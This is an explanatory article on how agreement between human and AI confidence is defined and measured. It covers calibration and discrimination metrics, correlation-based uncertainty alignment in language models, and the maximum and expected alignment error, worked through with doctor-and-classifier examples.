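# Agreement between human and AI confidence: how it is defined, measured and varied in experiments

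## What are a person's confidence and a model's confidence, and how can they be put on one scale?

In AI-assisted decision-making, a person makes a decision with a computer model's prediction available. The prediction usually comes with a numerical confidence score, and the person can also rate their own confidence as a number. Psychologists and computer scientists study how the two numbers relate because anyone who takes advice has to weigh the adviser's confidence against their own. In this literature, "alignment" concerns these confidence values, not an AI's goals.

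*Human-Aligned Calibration for AI-Assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2023) explains its model with a typical case, a doctor deciding whether to treat a patient. The outcome Y is 1 if the treatment would help the patient and 0 if it would not. The doctor examines the patient and estimates a 60% chance of benefit, so the human confidence is H = 0.60. A screen then shows 80%, the output of a classifier, which is a program trained on past patients to predict whether a new patient will benefit. The AI confidence is therefore A = 0.80. The doctor may revise the estimate, say to 70%, before deciding whether to treat. H and A are comparable here because both are probabilities of the same event, Y = 1, and the doctor gave H before seeing A.

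### Judge first, then revise

Decision scientists call this sequence the Judge Advisor System. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (Steyvers and Kumar, 2023) distinguishes it from designs that show the advice together with the problem, give it only on request, or delay it.

*Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) describes an experiment that used an online card game. In each of 24 rounds, the participant saw 21 cards from a pile of 65 red and black cards, and the game picked one card at random from the whole pile. The participant stated a confidence from 0 to 100 that this card was red and guessed its colour. After seeing the AI's confidence that it was red, the participant gave a second confidence and guess. A correct final guess earned a point, worth £0.12, and a wrong one lost a point. In the paper's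 example round, the participant's confidence rises from 23% to 30% after the AI gives 69%.

Psychologists measure this move with the weight of advice, which is the distance the person moved divided by the distance between the first answer and the advice. Here it is (30 − 23) / (69 − 23), or about 0.15, which is a small move. A weight of 0 means that the person didn't move, and 1 means that they fully adopted the advice. Vodrahalli, Daneshjou and colleagues (2021), in *Do Humans Trust Advice More if it Comes from AI?*, used this measure in a larger set of tasks, where people identified the period of paintings, recognised cities, spotted sarcasm and guessed incomes. Participants answered before and after the advice, on a slider from "definitely" one label to "definitely" the other. Later researchers have reused both datasets, most recently in *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*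 (2026).

Researchers ask for the first answer before showing the AI's because seeing the AI's confidence changes people's own. *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found that participants' average confidence moved towards the AI's while they worked with it. If the doctor stated a first figure only after seeing A, A would already have influenced it, and the two numbers would agree partly for that reason. Asking first works less well over a series of questions than for a single one. In the same study, participants answered each question before seeing the AI's answer to it, and their confidence still moved towards the AI's, presumably because of what they had seen on earlier questions.

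Recording a person's confidence before they see the AI's answer also helps predict whether they will switch to it. In an exploratory analysis, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) reports that each extra point of initial confidence was associated with about 42% lower odds of switching to a conflicting AI answer.

Asking people for their own answer first may also change their behaviour. Steyvers and Kumar suggest that committing to an answer prompts people to reflect and to recall more about the problem, although the studies they review differ on whether performance improves. If a doctor's software shows its estimate as soon as a file opens, the doctor never forms a separate H, so findings from the judge-then-revise procedure may not fully apply.

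### Sure of "yes", or sure of being right

A confidence of 70% means little until one knows what it is the probability of. Lichtenstein, Fischhoff and Phillips (1976), in *Calibration of Probabilities*, illustrate two ways of asking for confidence with the question of whether absinthe is a precious stone or a liqueur. In what they call the full-range method, the respondent gives the probability, from 0 to 1, that one named option, say "liqueur", is correct. This puts confidence on an outcome scale. In the half-range method, the respondent picks an option and then gives the probability that the pick is right, which puts confidence on a correctness scale. This probability should never be below 0.5, since someone less sure than that ought to have picked the other option.

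If a person has confidence c in their own answer, then H = c when the answer is "yes" and H = 1 − c when it is "no". A doctor who is 70% sure that the treatment will *not* help therefore has H = 0.30. In the other direction, a value above 0.5 implies the answer "yes" with confidence H, and a value below 0.5 implies "no" with confidence 1 − H. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez likewise drop the classifier's predicted label and keep only the probability of Y = 1, from which anyone can recover the label and the confidence in it. However, a value of exactly 0.5 does not reveal an answer, so the card game also records the guess.

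The conversion requires both the person's answer and their confidence in it. Li and colleagues' slider records both, because participants slid left for an income under $50,000 and right for one over it, from 51% to 100% on either side. If the data contained only "80% sure", it could not be converted. Ratings on a points scale are harder to convert, because turning points into a probability requires further assumptions. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance*, for example, average confidence before the AI's answer was 3.66 points.

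Suppose a doctor is 70% sure that a treatment will not help, and a classifier's output is 70% for "will help". Both have a confidence of 0.70 on the correctness scale, but on the outcome scale the doctor is at 0.30 and the classifier at 0.70, so they point to opposite decisions. Putting H on the correctness scale and A on the outcome scale is worse. H then rises when the doctor goes from 70% to 90% sure of "no", although the doctor's estimate of the chance of benefit has fallen from 0.30 to 0.10. Any measure that checks whether the outcome becomes more frequent as confidence rises, such as alignment error, would give meaningless results.

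Overconfidence looks different on the two scales, as Ariely, Au and colleagues (2000) describe in *The Effects of Averaging Subjective Probability Estimates Between and Within Judges*. On the correctness scale, overconfident people are right less often than they state. On the outcome scale, events they put at 90%, for example, happen less often than that, and events they put at 10% happen more often. If events happen less often than stated along the whole outcome scale, Ariely and colleagues call this a bias towards judging things true, not overconfidence. Folding the answers onto the correctness scale hides the difference between this bias and overconfidence.

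An ordinary two-way classifier computes a probability for Y = 1 directly. For large language models, the systems behind chatbots, Steyvers and Peters (2025), in *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models*, describe several sources of confidence. A researcher can prompt the model to state a percentage, read the probabilities it assigns to the possible answers, or ask the question repeatedly and count how often the answers agree. The researcher can also feed an answer back to the model and read the probability it assigns to "true". The probability of "yes" is already on the outcome scale, whereas the probability that a finished answer is true is on the correctness scale and must be converted. Probabilities read from the model's output tend to separate right answers from wrong ones better than percentages it states in words.

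In experiments, A is whatever the screen shows, whether or not it comes from a model. In Vodrahalli and colleagues' study, the "AI" advice was the average answer of about 50 earlier human respondents, which the researchers shifted at random in half the cases.

### Calibration, and the error that measures its absence

Once both numbers are on the outcome scale, each can be tested against what actually happens. The oldest test is calibration, which requires that among all cases someone puts at probability p, the outcome occurs in a fraction p of them. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, gives the example of ten cases at 0.7, seven of them correct. A single case provides very little evidence about calibration, since a treatment given a 70% chance of helping can fail even if the forecast was good.

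Real forecasts are rarely perfect, so researchers report the size of the shortfall, usually as the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the cases into bins by stated confidence, takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the observed frequency of the outcome, and averages the gaps with each bin weighted by its number of cases:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\,\bar{y}_b - \bar{p}_b\,\right|$$

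Here n_b is the number of cases in bin b, N the total number of cases, ȳ_b the observed frequency in the bin and p̄_b the average confidence. Suppose a doctor gives five patients a 90% chance of benefit, and four of them benefit. The doctor gives another five a 40% chance, and one benefits. The gaps are |0.8 − 0.9| = 0.1 and |0.2 − 0.4| = 0.2, and each bin holds half the patients, so the ECE is 0.15.

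Lichtenstein and colleagues list a "mean absolute discrepancy score" from 1961 that is essentially the same quantity as ECE. They complain that none of the measures then in use distinguished overconfidence from underconfidence. ECE has the same defect, because taking the absolute value removes the sign.

ECE also depends on the scale. Suppose a model's output is 0.8 for ten patients, all of whom benefit, and 0.2 for ten more, of whom four benefit. On the correctness scale, the model's confidence is 80% every time and it is right in 10 + 6 = 16 cases out of 20, which is also 80%, so its ECE is zero. On the outcome scale, the output for each group is 0.2 below the actual rate of benefit, so its ECE is 0.20. The two errors cancel on the correctness scale because all 20 cases fall into one group. *Classifier Calibration* (2021), a survey, calls the correctness-scale version "confidence calibration",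 and *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), an introduction to the field, ranks it as the weakest of the standard definitions. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez define calibration on the outcome scale, while Li and colleagues compute their participants' ECE on the correctness scale, so the two kinds of figures are not directly comparable.

### Discrimination is something else

A forecaster should also distinguish patients who will benefit from those who won't. This is called discrimination, and a common measure of it is the area under the curve (AUC). The AUC is the probability that the forecaster gave a higher value to a randomly chosen patient who benefits than to a randomly chosen patient who does not, with a tie counting as half. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect sorting scores 1.

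The table applies both measures to ten patients of whom five benefit. The first row is the doctor from the ECE example.

| Forecaster | Values given | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.9 to five patients (four benefit), 0.4 to five (one benefits) | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Recalibrated doctor | the same groups, at 0.8 and 0.2 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Constant forecaster | 0.5 to everyone | 0 | 0.50 |
| Timid expert | 0.6 to the five who benefit, 0.4 to the five who do not | 0.40 | 1.00 |

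The constant forecaster is perfectly calibrated, but it gives every patient the same probability and so cannot distinguish between them. The timid expert has the worst calibration of the four despite sorting every patient correctly. Recalibrating the doctor changes the probabilities but not their order, so the AUC does not change.

Real systems are underconfident, like the timid expert, more often than one might expect. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) describes a neural network that was about 94% accurate at recognising blasts, immature white blood cells that can be a sign of cancer, but gave probabilities far too cautious for that accuracy. The researchers moved its probabilities closer to 0 and 1 without changing any classifications, and its calibration error, measured as a mean squared gap rather than an ECE, fell from 0.036 to 0.005. By contrast, Steyvers and Peters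 show results for GPT-3.5, an older language model, that overstated its accuracy, although its confidence was higher for a correct answer than for an incorrect one 78% of the time. This 78% is an AUC that compares correct answers with incorrect ones, so it belongs to the correctness scale.

The recalibrated doctor and the constant forecaster are both perfectly calibrated, yet they differ by 0.30 on every one of the ten patients. They differ because they have different information, not because either has made a mistake. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's model allows for this by letting the person observe features that the classifier never receives. A doctor, for example, may notice how a patient walks into the room. In the card game, the participant sees 21 cards, while the AI's figure carries about 13 cards' worth of information by their estimate.

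A gap between H and A therefore doesn't prove that either number is wrong, and closing it can do harm. If the recalibrated doctor deferred to the constant forecaster and gave every patient 50%, the two would always agree and the doctor's ECE would stay at zero, but the doctor's AUC would drop from 0.80 to 0.50.

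## In what different senses can human and AI confidence agree?

Researchers who say that human and AI confidence "agree" or "align" may mean that the two numbers are close, that they rise and fall together from case to case, or that they are consistent with outcomes, so that the outcome does not become less likely when both confidences go up. A doctor and a classifier can agree in one of these senses but not in another.

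### Closeness

The confidence gap for a single case is |H − A|. For the doctor at 60% and the classifier at 80%, it is 20 points. Over N cases, researchers can either average the gaps or take the gap between the averages:

$$\text{average gap} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i}|H_i - A_i| \qquad\qquad \text{gap between averages} = |\bar{H} - \bar{A}|$$

The difference between average human confidence and average AI confidence is never larger than the average gap between them on individual cases. It can be much smaller, because cases in which the person is more confident offset cases in which the AI is.

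Li and colleagues measured agreement as the gap between averages, following earlier experiments on people working in pairs and groups. They compared each participant's average confidence over 40 questions with the AI's average of 80.40%. A participant who was 80% sure of every answer would have a gap of 0.4 percentage points, and one who was 60% sure of half the answers and 100% sure of the rest would have the same gap. Because these confidences were on the correctness scale, so would a participant who was always 80% sure but contradicted the AI on all 40 questions. The measure suits the study's purpose, which was to test whether a person's general level of confidence drifts towards the AI's, but it can't show whether the two agree about any particular case.

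### Moving together

Correlation ignores the level of the two confidences and measures whether they vary together. The usual version is Pearson's r:

$$r = \frac{\sum_i (H_i - \bar{H})(A_i - \bar{A})}{\sqrt{\sum_i (H_i - \bar{H})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_i (A_i - \bar{A})^2}}$$

Pearson's r ranges from −1, when the points (H, A) lie exactly on a falling straight line, to 1, when they lie exactly on a rising one. Spearman's rank correlation, written ρ, applies the same formula after replacing each value with its rank, so it reaches 1 whenever the two orderings match. If the doctor gives four patients 0.20, 0.40, 0.60 and 0.80 and the classifier gives them 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.99, Spearman's ρ is 1 but Pearson's r is 0.80. If either set of values is constant, neither correlation is defined, because the denominator is zero.

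The table shows three invented pairs of a doctor and an AI. Each pair rates four equal-sized groups of patients, and every patient in a group gets the same two values.

| Pair | H for the four groups | A for the four groups | Average gap | Gap between averages | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | 0.10, 0.30, 0.50, 0.70 | 0.30, 0.50, 0.70, 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 1 |
| Mirrored | 0.20, 0.40, 0.60, 0.80 | 0.80, 0.60, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.40 | 0 | −1 |
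| Hesitant | 0.49, 0.51, 0.49, 0.51 | 0.49, 0.49, 0.51, 0.51 | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |

The offset AI's confidence is always 20 points above the doctor's, yet the two are perfectly correlated. The mirrored doctor and AI have the same average confidence, so they agree completely when agreement is measured by the gap between averages, even though they rank the patients in opposite orders. The hesitant pair are never more than two points apart, but knowing which patients the doctor rates higher doesn't help predict which ones the AI rates higher.

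Changing a model can also improve one kind of agreement between real confidence scores while worsening another. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the confidence a model states in words with the probability it assigns to its answer, testing 30 models on eight classification tasks. Versions trained to follow instructions had a slightly higher average correlation between the two scores than their base versions (0.172 against 0.118, just short of statistical significance). But their two scores were further apart, and their stated confidence was worse calibrated, with an expected calibration error of 0.287 against 0.191. The study had no human participants, so it did not measure human–AI agreement.

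In the same study, the correlation was 0.48 when Zhang and colleagues first averaged each score over a whole task for a given model and prompt, but it averaged only 0.135 on individual questions. The correlation between averages would therefore greatly overstate the agreement that matters to someone deciding whether to trust a particular answer.

### Consistency with outcomes

Gaps and correlations are calculated from H and A alone. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's definition also uses what happened. Take any two combinations of confidence values, (h, a) and (h′, a′), where neither value is lower in the second combination: h ≤ h′ and a ≤ a′. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call the AI's confidence perfectly aligned with the person's if, for every such pair,

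$$P(Y=1 \mid H=h, A=a) \;\le\; P(Y=1 \mid H=h', A=a')$$

A pair that breaks this rule is an alignment violation, and the maximum alignment error (MAE) is the size of the largest violation. The rule also covers pairs in which one confidence rises and the other stays the same. For example, among patients for whom the doctor's confidence is 60%, those with higher AI confidence must benefit at least as often as those with lower AI confidence.

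Suppose that 20%, 40%, 60% and 80% of patients benefit in the offset pair's four groups, ordered from lowest to highest confidence. There is no violation, because groups with higher confidence values also benefit more often. If the rates are instead 20%, 60%, 40% and 80%, the patients at (0.50, 0.70) have higher values from both the doctor and the AI than the patients at (0.30, 0.50) but benefit less often (40% against 60%). This is a violation of 20 points. The confidence values are the same in both scenarios, so the gap is still 0.20 and the correlation is still 1. A doctor and an AI that always give identical numbers can still be badly misaligned in this sense, if both give higher numbers to patients who benefit less often.

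The mirrored pair cannot have a violation. Whenever the doctor's value rises, the AI's falls, so no two groups meet the condition for a comparison. The pair therefore counts as perfectly aligned whatever happens to the patients, even though the correlation between the two values is −1.

Alignment depends only on the order of the values, so it also doesn't require accurate probabilities. Moving every A halfway to 0.5 would change neither the violations nor their sizes, but it could make the classifier's calibration much worse. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez therefore use a separate term, "human-aligned calibration", for confidence that is both aligned and calibrated.

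Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez made alignment worse in their card game by skewing the cards people saw towards the AI's figure. Among piles with the same AI figure, some were redder than the figure and others less red. One group of participants saw extra black cards from the redder piles and extra red cards from the less red ones. For a given AI figure, they would therefore tend to be more confident of red when red was less likely. Their MAE was 0.20, compared with 0.06 for participants whose cards were not skewed.

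### Language models and the spread of human answers

Since 2025, several groups have asked whether language models are uncertain about the same questions as people. They call this "uncertainty alignment" or something similar, and they measure it by correlation. None of them had a person and a model state a probability for the same outcome. On the human side, they mostly used the spread of answers in a group, which they summarised as entropy:

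$$-\sum_k p_k \log_2 p_k$$

Here p_k is the share of people who chose answer k. Entropy is 0 if everyone chooses the same answer and highest if the answers are evenly split. The same formula measures a model's uncertainty when applied to the probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

In the first of these studies, *Investigating Human-Aligned Large Language Model Uncertainty*, Moore, Watson and colleagues (2025) used only 38 questions without a correct answer from Pew Research Center surveys, each with at least 5,079 respondents. They computed eight uncertainty measures for Llama and Mistral models and counted a correlation of at least 0.3 in either direction as meaningful. Entropy over the ten most probable next words or word fragments did best. The measure closest to a stated confidence, which was based on the models' judgments of their own answers, did not reach the threshold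 for most models.

*Human-Alignment and Calibration of Inference-Time Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Moore, Roberts and Watson, 2025), a larger follow-up, found stronger correlations. It added 2,998 questions from the Roper Center, an archive of opinion polls, and tested ten models of up to 8 billion parameters. Several entropy measures had a Pearson correlation of at least 0.5 with the spread of human answers for every model. But the models chose the most popular human answer only 27% to 43% of the time, compared with about 26.5% for random guessing. Their ranking of the remaining answers was also close to chance, averaging about 0.48 on a scale from 0 (the same order as people's) to 1 (the reverse order), where chance would give 0.5.

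People and a model can be equally uncertain but favor different answers, because entropy does not depend on which answer is most popular. If 70% of people say "yes" and a model gives "no" a probability of 70%, both distributions have an entropy of 0.88 bits. Confidence on the correctness scale can also match when the answers differ.

Part of the high correlation may also come from the number of options. Both people and models can spread their answers more widely over eight options than over two, and the study's entropy formula does not adjust for this. The group's next study, *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (Moore, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), reported weaker results. It adjusted the human entropy and used Spearman correlations for 30 models of up to 13 billion parameters. The correlations were weak to moderate on 421 general-knowledge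 questions with four options each. They appeared only for some models and measures on 504 reading-comprehension questions, and were consistent but very weak on 8,724 opinion questions in the style of the game show *Family Feud*. The datasets also differ in other ways, so the adjustment may not explain the drop.

In that 2026 study, models trained to follow instructions generally matched human uncertainty less well than their base versions did. Moore and colleagues also tried to predict the spread of human answers from the models' internal activations. For one 9-billion-parameter model, this gave a correlation of about 0.6, while the best measure based on its output reached 0.32. The comparison favours the activations, because the researchers fitted a regression to the human data only for the activations. Still, it suggests that the models represent more about human disagreement than their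 answer probabilities show.

Other groups have found weak correlations on different tasks. Inoshita, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty*, used 2,000 Reddit comments, each labelled with emotions by three to five people. They asked four language models for 40 labels per comment and compared the entropy of each model's labels with that of the human labels. The Spearman correlations were between 0.20 and 0.24 for GPT-5.4-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two smaller open models. A much older type of model, trained on the same labelled dataset, reached 0.47. With so few people per comment, the human entropies are rough estimates, which probably lowers all of these correlations.

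Inoshita and colleagues also compared the share of people who chose a particular emotion with the share of a model's responses that chose it. Unlike entropy, this measure depends on which emotion was chosen. The correlations varied by emotion, which a single overall correlation would not show. They were between 0.59 and 0.76 for gratitude, but only between 0.10 and 0.15 for approval. The models matched people best on emotions that people express in explicit words, such as "thanks".

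None of these studies tested the strongest current models, so the correlations may be different for them.

### A group's disagreement and a person's doubt

The spread of a group's answers doesn't measure how confident its members are. If five of ten doctors are certain that a treatment will help and the other five are certain that it won't, the entropy of their answers is at its maximum, yet no doctor has any doubt. If all ten instead say "yes" with 55% confidence, the entropy is zero, although each doctor is close to guessing. According to the study of Pew questions, its results may not apply to individual people.

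Riedler, Orth and colleagues (2026), in *In the Eye of the Beholder*, measured both whether people agreed and how confident they were. Five people judged whether a sentence followed from a caption, contradicted it, or did neither, then judged the same sentence against the photograph the caption described. They also rated their confidence from 1 to 6. For captions, average confidence fell from 5.39 when all five agreed to 4.67 when they split three to two, so people were still fairly confident when they disagreed.

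Riedler and colleagues then correlated the uncertainty of 13 models that can process images with two human measures: the entropy of people's labels and their average stated confidence, reversed so that higher values meant less sure. The median Spearman correlation was 0.235 for captions and 0.147 for photographs. This comes closer than the survey studies to comparing a model's confidence with one person's, but it still averages five people's ratings. Because those ratings use a points scale, they can be correlated with model uncertainty but can't be used to calculate a confidence gap.

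Moore and colleagues' 2026 study used response time as another stand-in for individual uncertainty, since people tend to take longer when they are unsure. The models' uncertainty correlated with response time only sporadically on multiple-choice questions, and hardly at all when people and models produced the answer themselves. The response times were also averages over many people. To find out whether a model's confidence tracks one person's, researchers would need that person's own ratings on many cases, as in the card game.

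### Which sense suits which question

A confidence gap is the right measure of whether people's confidence moves towards the AI's, but a smaller gap may be a bad sign. Li and colleagues point out that if people's confidence changes while their accuracy stays the same, their calibration changes too. Their participants were right about 64% of the time on their own, so one who adopted the AI's average confidence of 80% without becoming more accurate would be overconfident by about 16 percentage points. Li and colleagues add that convergence makes it harder to divide the work. Giving each decision to whoever is more confident stops being useful once the person and the AI always report similar confidence.

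Correlation is a suitable measure of whether the same cases are difficult for people and models. Whether this kind of agreement is desirable depends on what the model is for. As Moore and colleagues note, people might find a model easier to work with if it is uncertain about the same cases as they are, because they could rely on their experience of working with other people. But a model that is uncertain about different cases could help where they are weak. A doctor who wants a second opinion on hard cases, for example, gains little from a classifier that is uncertain about the same ones.

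Consistency with outcomes is the relevant sense when someone has to combine their own confidence with an AI's to make a decision. People naturally lean further towards "yes" as either confidence rises, which is sound only if positive outcomes are more frequent at higher confidence. Alignment also makes the best decision rule easier to learn. With four levels of human confidence and 12 possible AI values, there are 48 combinations, and in general a person may have to learn the best decision for each one separately. *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment* proves that under perfect alignment the best rule is one cutoff on the AI's confidence for each level of human confidence, so the person in this example has four cutoffs to learn.

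The paper evaluates learning methods by their regret, the total benefit lost over T decisions compared with always using the best rule. In general, no learning method can guarantee expected regret that grows more slowly than √(|𝓗|·|𝓐|·T), where |𝓗| and |𝓐| are the numbers of possible human and AI values. Under perfect alignment, a simple method keeps expected regret to the order of √(|𝓗|·T·log T), however many values the AI can display.

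An AI can be perfectly aligned with a doctor and still add no information. Suppose the AI is the constant forecaster, which gives every patient 50%, and the rate of benefit rises with the doctor's estimate, H. There are no violations, because A never changes and H ranks the patients correctly. A low alignment error is therefore of little use unless the AI also discriminates well.

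## How is alignment error defined and computed?

To compute an alignment error, a researcher needs three facts about each past case: the person's confidence H before seeing the AI's, the AI's confidence A, and whether the outcome was positive. The researcher groups the cases by H and A, finds how often the outcome was positive in each group, and looks for pairs of groups that are in the wrong order.

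### From single cases to cells

Alignment is defined by comparing probabilities such as P(Y = 1 | H = h, A = a), which must be estimated from groups of cases because a single case gives only a yes or a no. If people can answer anywhere from 0 to 100, few cases will share exactly the same values of H and A. Researchers therefore sort the values into bins, and all cases with the same binned H and the same binned A form a cell.

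Papers have used different bins. In their 2023 paper, Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez used 15,063 predictions from Vodrahalli and colleagues' tasks. They split human confidence into low, middle and high, with about a third of the answers in each, and AI confidence into eight bins of equal width, which makes 24 cells. In the card game, they cut the human scale into four equal ranges and put an answer of exactly 50 in the upper or lower range depending on the colour the participant guessed. AI confidence had only 12 possible values, so there were 48 cells.

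The next step is to divide the number of positive outcomes in each cell by the number of cases in it. The 2023 analysis left out cells with fewer than 30 cases, because a frequency based on few cases can easily produce a violation by chance. The cells also pool answers from many people, which was unavoidable in the card game because one participant played 24 rounds and could not have filled 48 cells. The resulting alignment error describes how the AI fits a group of people and may not hold for any one of them.

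The last step is to compare every ordered pair of cells, meaning every pair with h ≤ h′ and a ≤ a′, and record the size of each violation. With m levels of human confidence and n of AI confidence, there are m(m + 1)/2 × n(n + 1)/2 ordered pairs, including each cell paired with itself. This gives 216 pairs for the 24 cells and 780 for the 48 cells.

### An example with four cells

Suppose a hospital has records of 400 patients. The doctor's confidence that a treatment would help was either low or high, the classifier's was either 0.4 or 0.6, and each of the four combinations occurred 100 times. The table shows the share of patients who benefited.

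| | A = 0.4 | A = 0.6 | Both AI values together |
|---|---|---|---|
| H low | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.45 |
| H high | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.55 |
| Both doctor levels together | 0.4 | 0.6 | |

The classifier is perfectly calibrated. Of the 200 patients it puts at 0.4, 60 + 20 = 80 (40%) benefit, and of the 200 it puts at 0.6, 30 + 90 = 120 (60%) benefit. Overall, patients also benefit more often when the doctor's confidence is high (55%) than when it is low (45%).

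Five pairs of different cells meet the condition for a comparison:

| First cell | Second cell | Change in frequency | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| H low, A = 0.4 | H high, A = 0.4 | 0.6 to 0.2 | 0.4 |
| H low, A = 0.4 | H low, A = 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.3 | 0.3 |
| H low, A = 0.4 | H high, A = 0.6 | 0.6 to 0.9 | none |
| H high, A = 0.4 | H high, A = 0.6 | 0.2 to 0.9 | none |
| H low, A = 0.6 | H high, A = 0.6 | 0.3 to 0.9 | none |

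The sixth pair, (H high, A = 0.4) and (H low, A = 0.6), is not comparable, because the AI's confidence rises while the doctor's falls.

The first violation means that among patients the classifier rates at 0.4, those the doctor is more hopeful about benefit less often. The second means that among patients the doctor is doubtful about, those the classifier rates higher benefit less often. Neither violation shows up in the averages, because each average mixes patients for whom the ordering is right with patients for whom it is wrong.

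The card game showed a similar but less stark pattern. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez skewed one group's cards towards the AI's figure. The AI's expected calibration error was lower in that group (0.036) than in the group with unskewed cards (0.055), but the alignment error was larger.

Bins that are too coarse can hide violations. Merging the doctor's two levels would leave only two cells, with frequencies of 0.4 and 0.6, and no violation. Merging the classifier's two values would also hide the violations.

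Merging can also create a violation where there was none. Suppose that when A = 0.4, the benefit rates are 20% at the doctor's lower level and 50% at the higher one, and that when A = 0.6, they are 30% and 60%. These cells are perfectly aligned. Suppose also that 90% of the patients at A = 0.4 come from the doctor's higher level and 90% of those at A = 0.6 come from the lower one. With the two levels merged, 47% of patients at A = 0.4 benefit but only 33% at A = 0.6, an apparent violation of 14 points.

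### The largest violation and the average one

The maximum alignment error is the largest drop over all ordered pairs:

$$\text{MAE} = \max_{h \le h',\; a \le a'} \Big[ P(Y=1 \mid H=h, A=a) - P(Y=1 \mid H=h', A=a') \Big]$$

The largest violation in the example is 0.4. It cannot be negative, because a cell paired with itself gives a difference of zero. It is measured separately because it limits how much a person can lose by trusting higher confidence more. Statisticians also use its abbreviation, MAE, for the unrelated "mean absolute error".

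The expected alignment error adds up all the violations and divides by a count N:

$$\text{EAE} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{h \le h',\; a \le a'} \Big[ P(Y=1 \mid H=h, A=a) - P(Y=1 \mid H=h', A=a') \Big]_+$$

The small plus sign means that a negative difference counts as zero. In the example the sum is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. The EAE then depends on what N counts, and the published descriptions do not agree:

| What N counts | N | EAE in the example |
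|---|---|---|
| All ordered pairs, each cell with itself included | 9 | 0.078 |
| Ordered pairs of different cells | 5 | 0.14 |
| Cells | 4 | 0.175 |
| Violations | 2 | 0.35 |

The 2023 paper and the card-game paper both define N as the number of pairs with h ≤ h′ and a ≤ a′. Read literally, this includes each cell paired with itself, so the EAE is 0.7/9. The formula printed in the 2026 paper, *Learning to Decide with AI Assistance under Human-Alignment*, divides by the number of cells instead, which gives 0.7/4, more than twice as much. The 2023 paper also describes the EAE as an average "across cells violating alignment", which would suggest the last row, but the formula next to that description does not.

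The errors reported in the 2026 paper cannot have come from its printed formula. The sum of all violations is at least as large as the largest one, so N must be at least MAE divided by EAE. For the card-game group with unskewed cards, the paper reports an MAE of 0.06 and an EAE of 0.0003, which requires an N of about 200, or more than 150 after allowing for rounding, but there are only 48 cells. In the city-recognition task, the figures are 0.065 and 0.00027, so N must be well over 200, but the paper's bins make only 40 cells. Both results are possible if N counts ordered pairs, of which there are 780 and 550 respectively. The card-game values are also identical to those published in 2025, and the captions refer to the 2023 definition. The printed divisor is therefore probably a mistake, but anyone who uses it will get numbers that can't be compared with the paper's own.

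Dividing by pairs also makes the result less sensitive to how finely the classifier's values are binned. Suppose the hospital split each of the classifier's two values into two narrower bins, with the same benefit rates in both halves. The MAE would still be 0.4, but the violations would add up to 2.4, because the same two problems would appear in more pairs of cells. Dividing by the 30 ordered pairs gives 0.08, almost the same as before. Dividing by the eight cells gives 0.3, up from 0.175, even though the classifier's fit with the doctor hasn't changed.

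Published EAE values are small because most pairs contain no violation. In the card game, the EAE was about 23 times as high with skewed cards (0.00693) as with unskewed ones, while the MAE was about three times as high. Neither ratio measures how much worse off participants with skewed cards were.

Errors from different papers aren't directly comparable, even if N means the same thing in both, because the papers may bin predictions differently. *Learning to Decide* used the same 15,063 predictions as the 2023 paper but sorted them into four human confidence levels and ten AI bins. On the income-guessing task, the MAE rose from 0.298 in the 2023 paper to 0.673, and the EAE rose from 0.0090 to 0.0298. On the sarcasm task, the EAE fell from 0.0038 to 0.00097. It is safer to compare errors within one paper, between groups or tasks binned the same way.

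### α-alignment

Real data will almost never be perfectly aligned, so the 2023 paper's theory uses a looser condition with a tolerance, α. Take all the cases at one level h of human confidence and call them S_h. The AI's confidence is α-aligned with the person's if, at every level, one can keep a subset S̃_h containing at least a fraction 1 − α/2 of those cases, so that for all h ≤ h′ and a ≤ a′:

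$$P(Y=1 \mid A=a,\ \text{case in } \tilde{S}_h) - P(Y=1 \mid A=a',\ \text{case in } \tilde{S}_{h'}) \;\le\; \alpha$$

The tolerance therefore caps any violation at α and lets the analyst set aside up to α/2 of the cases at each level before checking. If α is 0.1, for example, no remaining violation may exceed 10 points, and up to 5% of the cases at each level may be left out. If α is 0, no cases may be left out and no violation is allowed, which is perfect alignment.

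An AI is always α-aligned when α equals its MAE, because nothing needs to be set aside. In the four-cell example, α cannot be below 0.4 if nothing else distinguishes the patients within a cell. A smaller α would require setting aside a whole cell, which holds half of the patients at its level, but less than 20% may be set aside.

The allowance matters when the offending cell is rare. Suppose the hospital's records contained only five patients with low doctor confidence and A = 0.4, three of whom benefited, and the other cells were unchanged. The MAE would still be 0.4. But these five make up less than 5% of the 105 patients at the doctor's low level, so an α of 0.1 allows the analyst to set them all aside. The three remaining cells contain no violation, and the classifier is 0.1-aligned. (It is no longer calibrated, since most of its patients at 0.4 now have only a 20% rate of benefit, but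 alignment does not require calibration.)

For binned data, an appendix to Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez's 2023 paper applies the allowance to individual cells. If the AI's bins have width λ, a cell can be ignored when it holds at most (α/2) × λ of the cases at its level. Each level has 1/λ cells, so the ignored cells together hold at most α/2 of the cases at that level.

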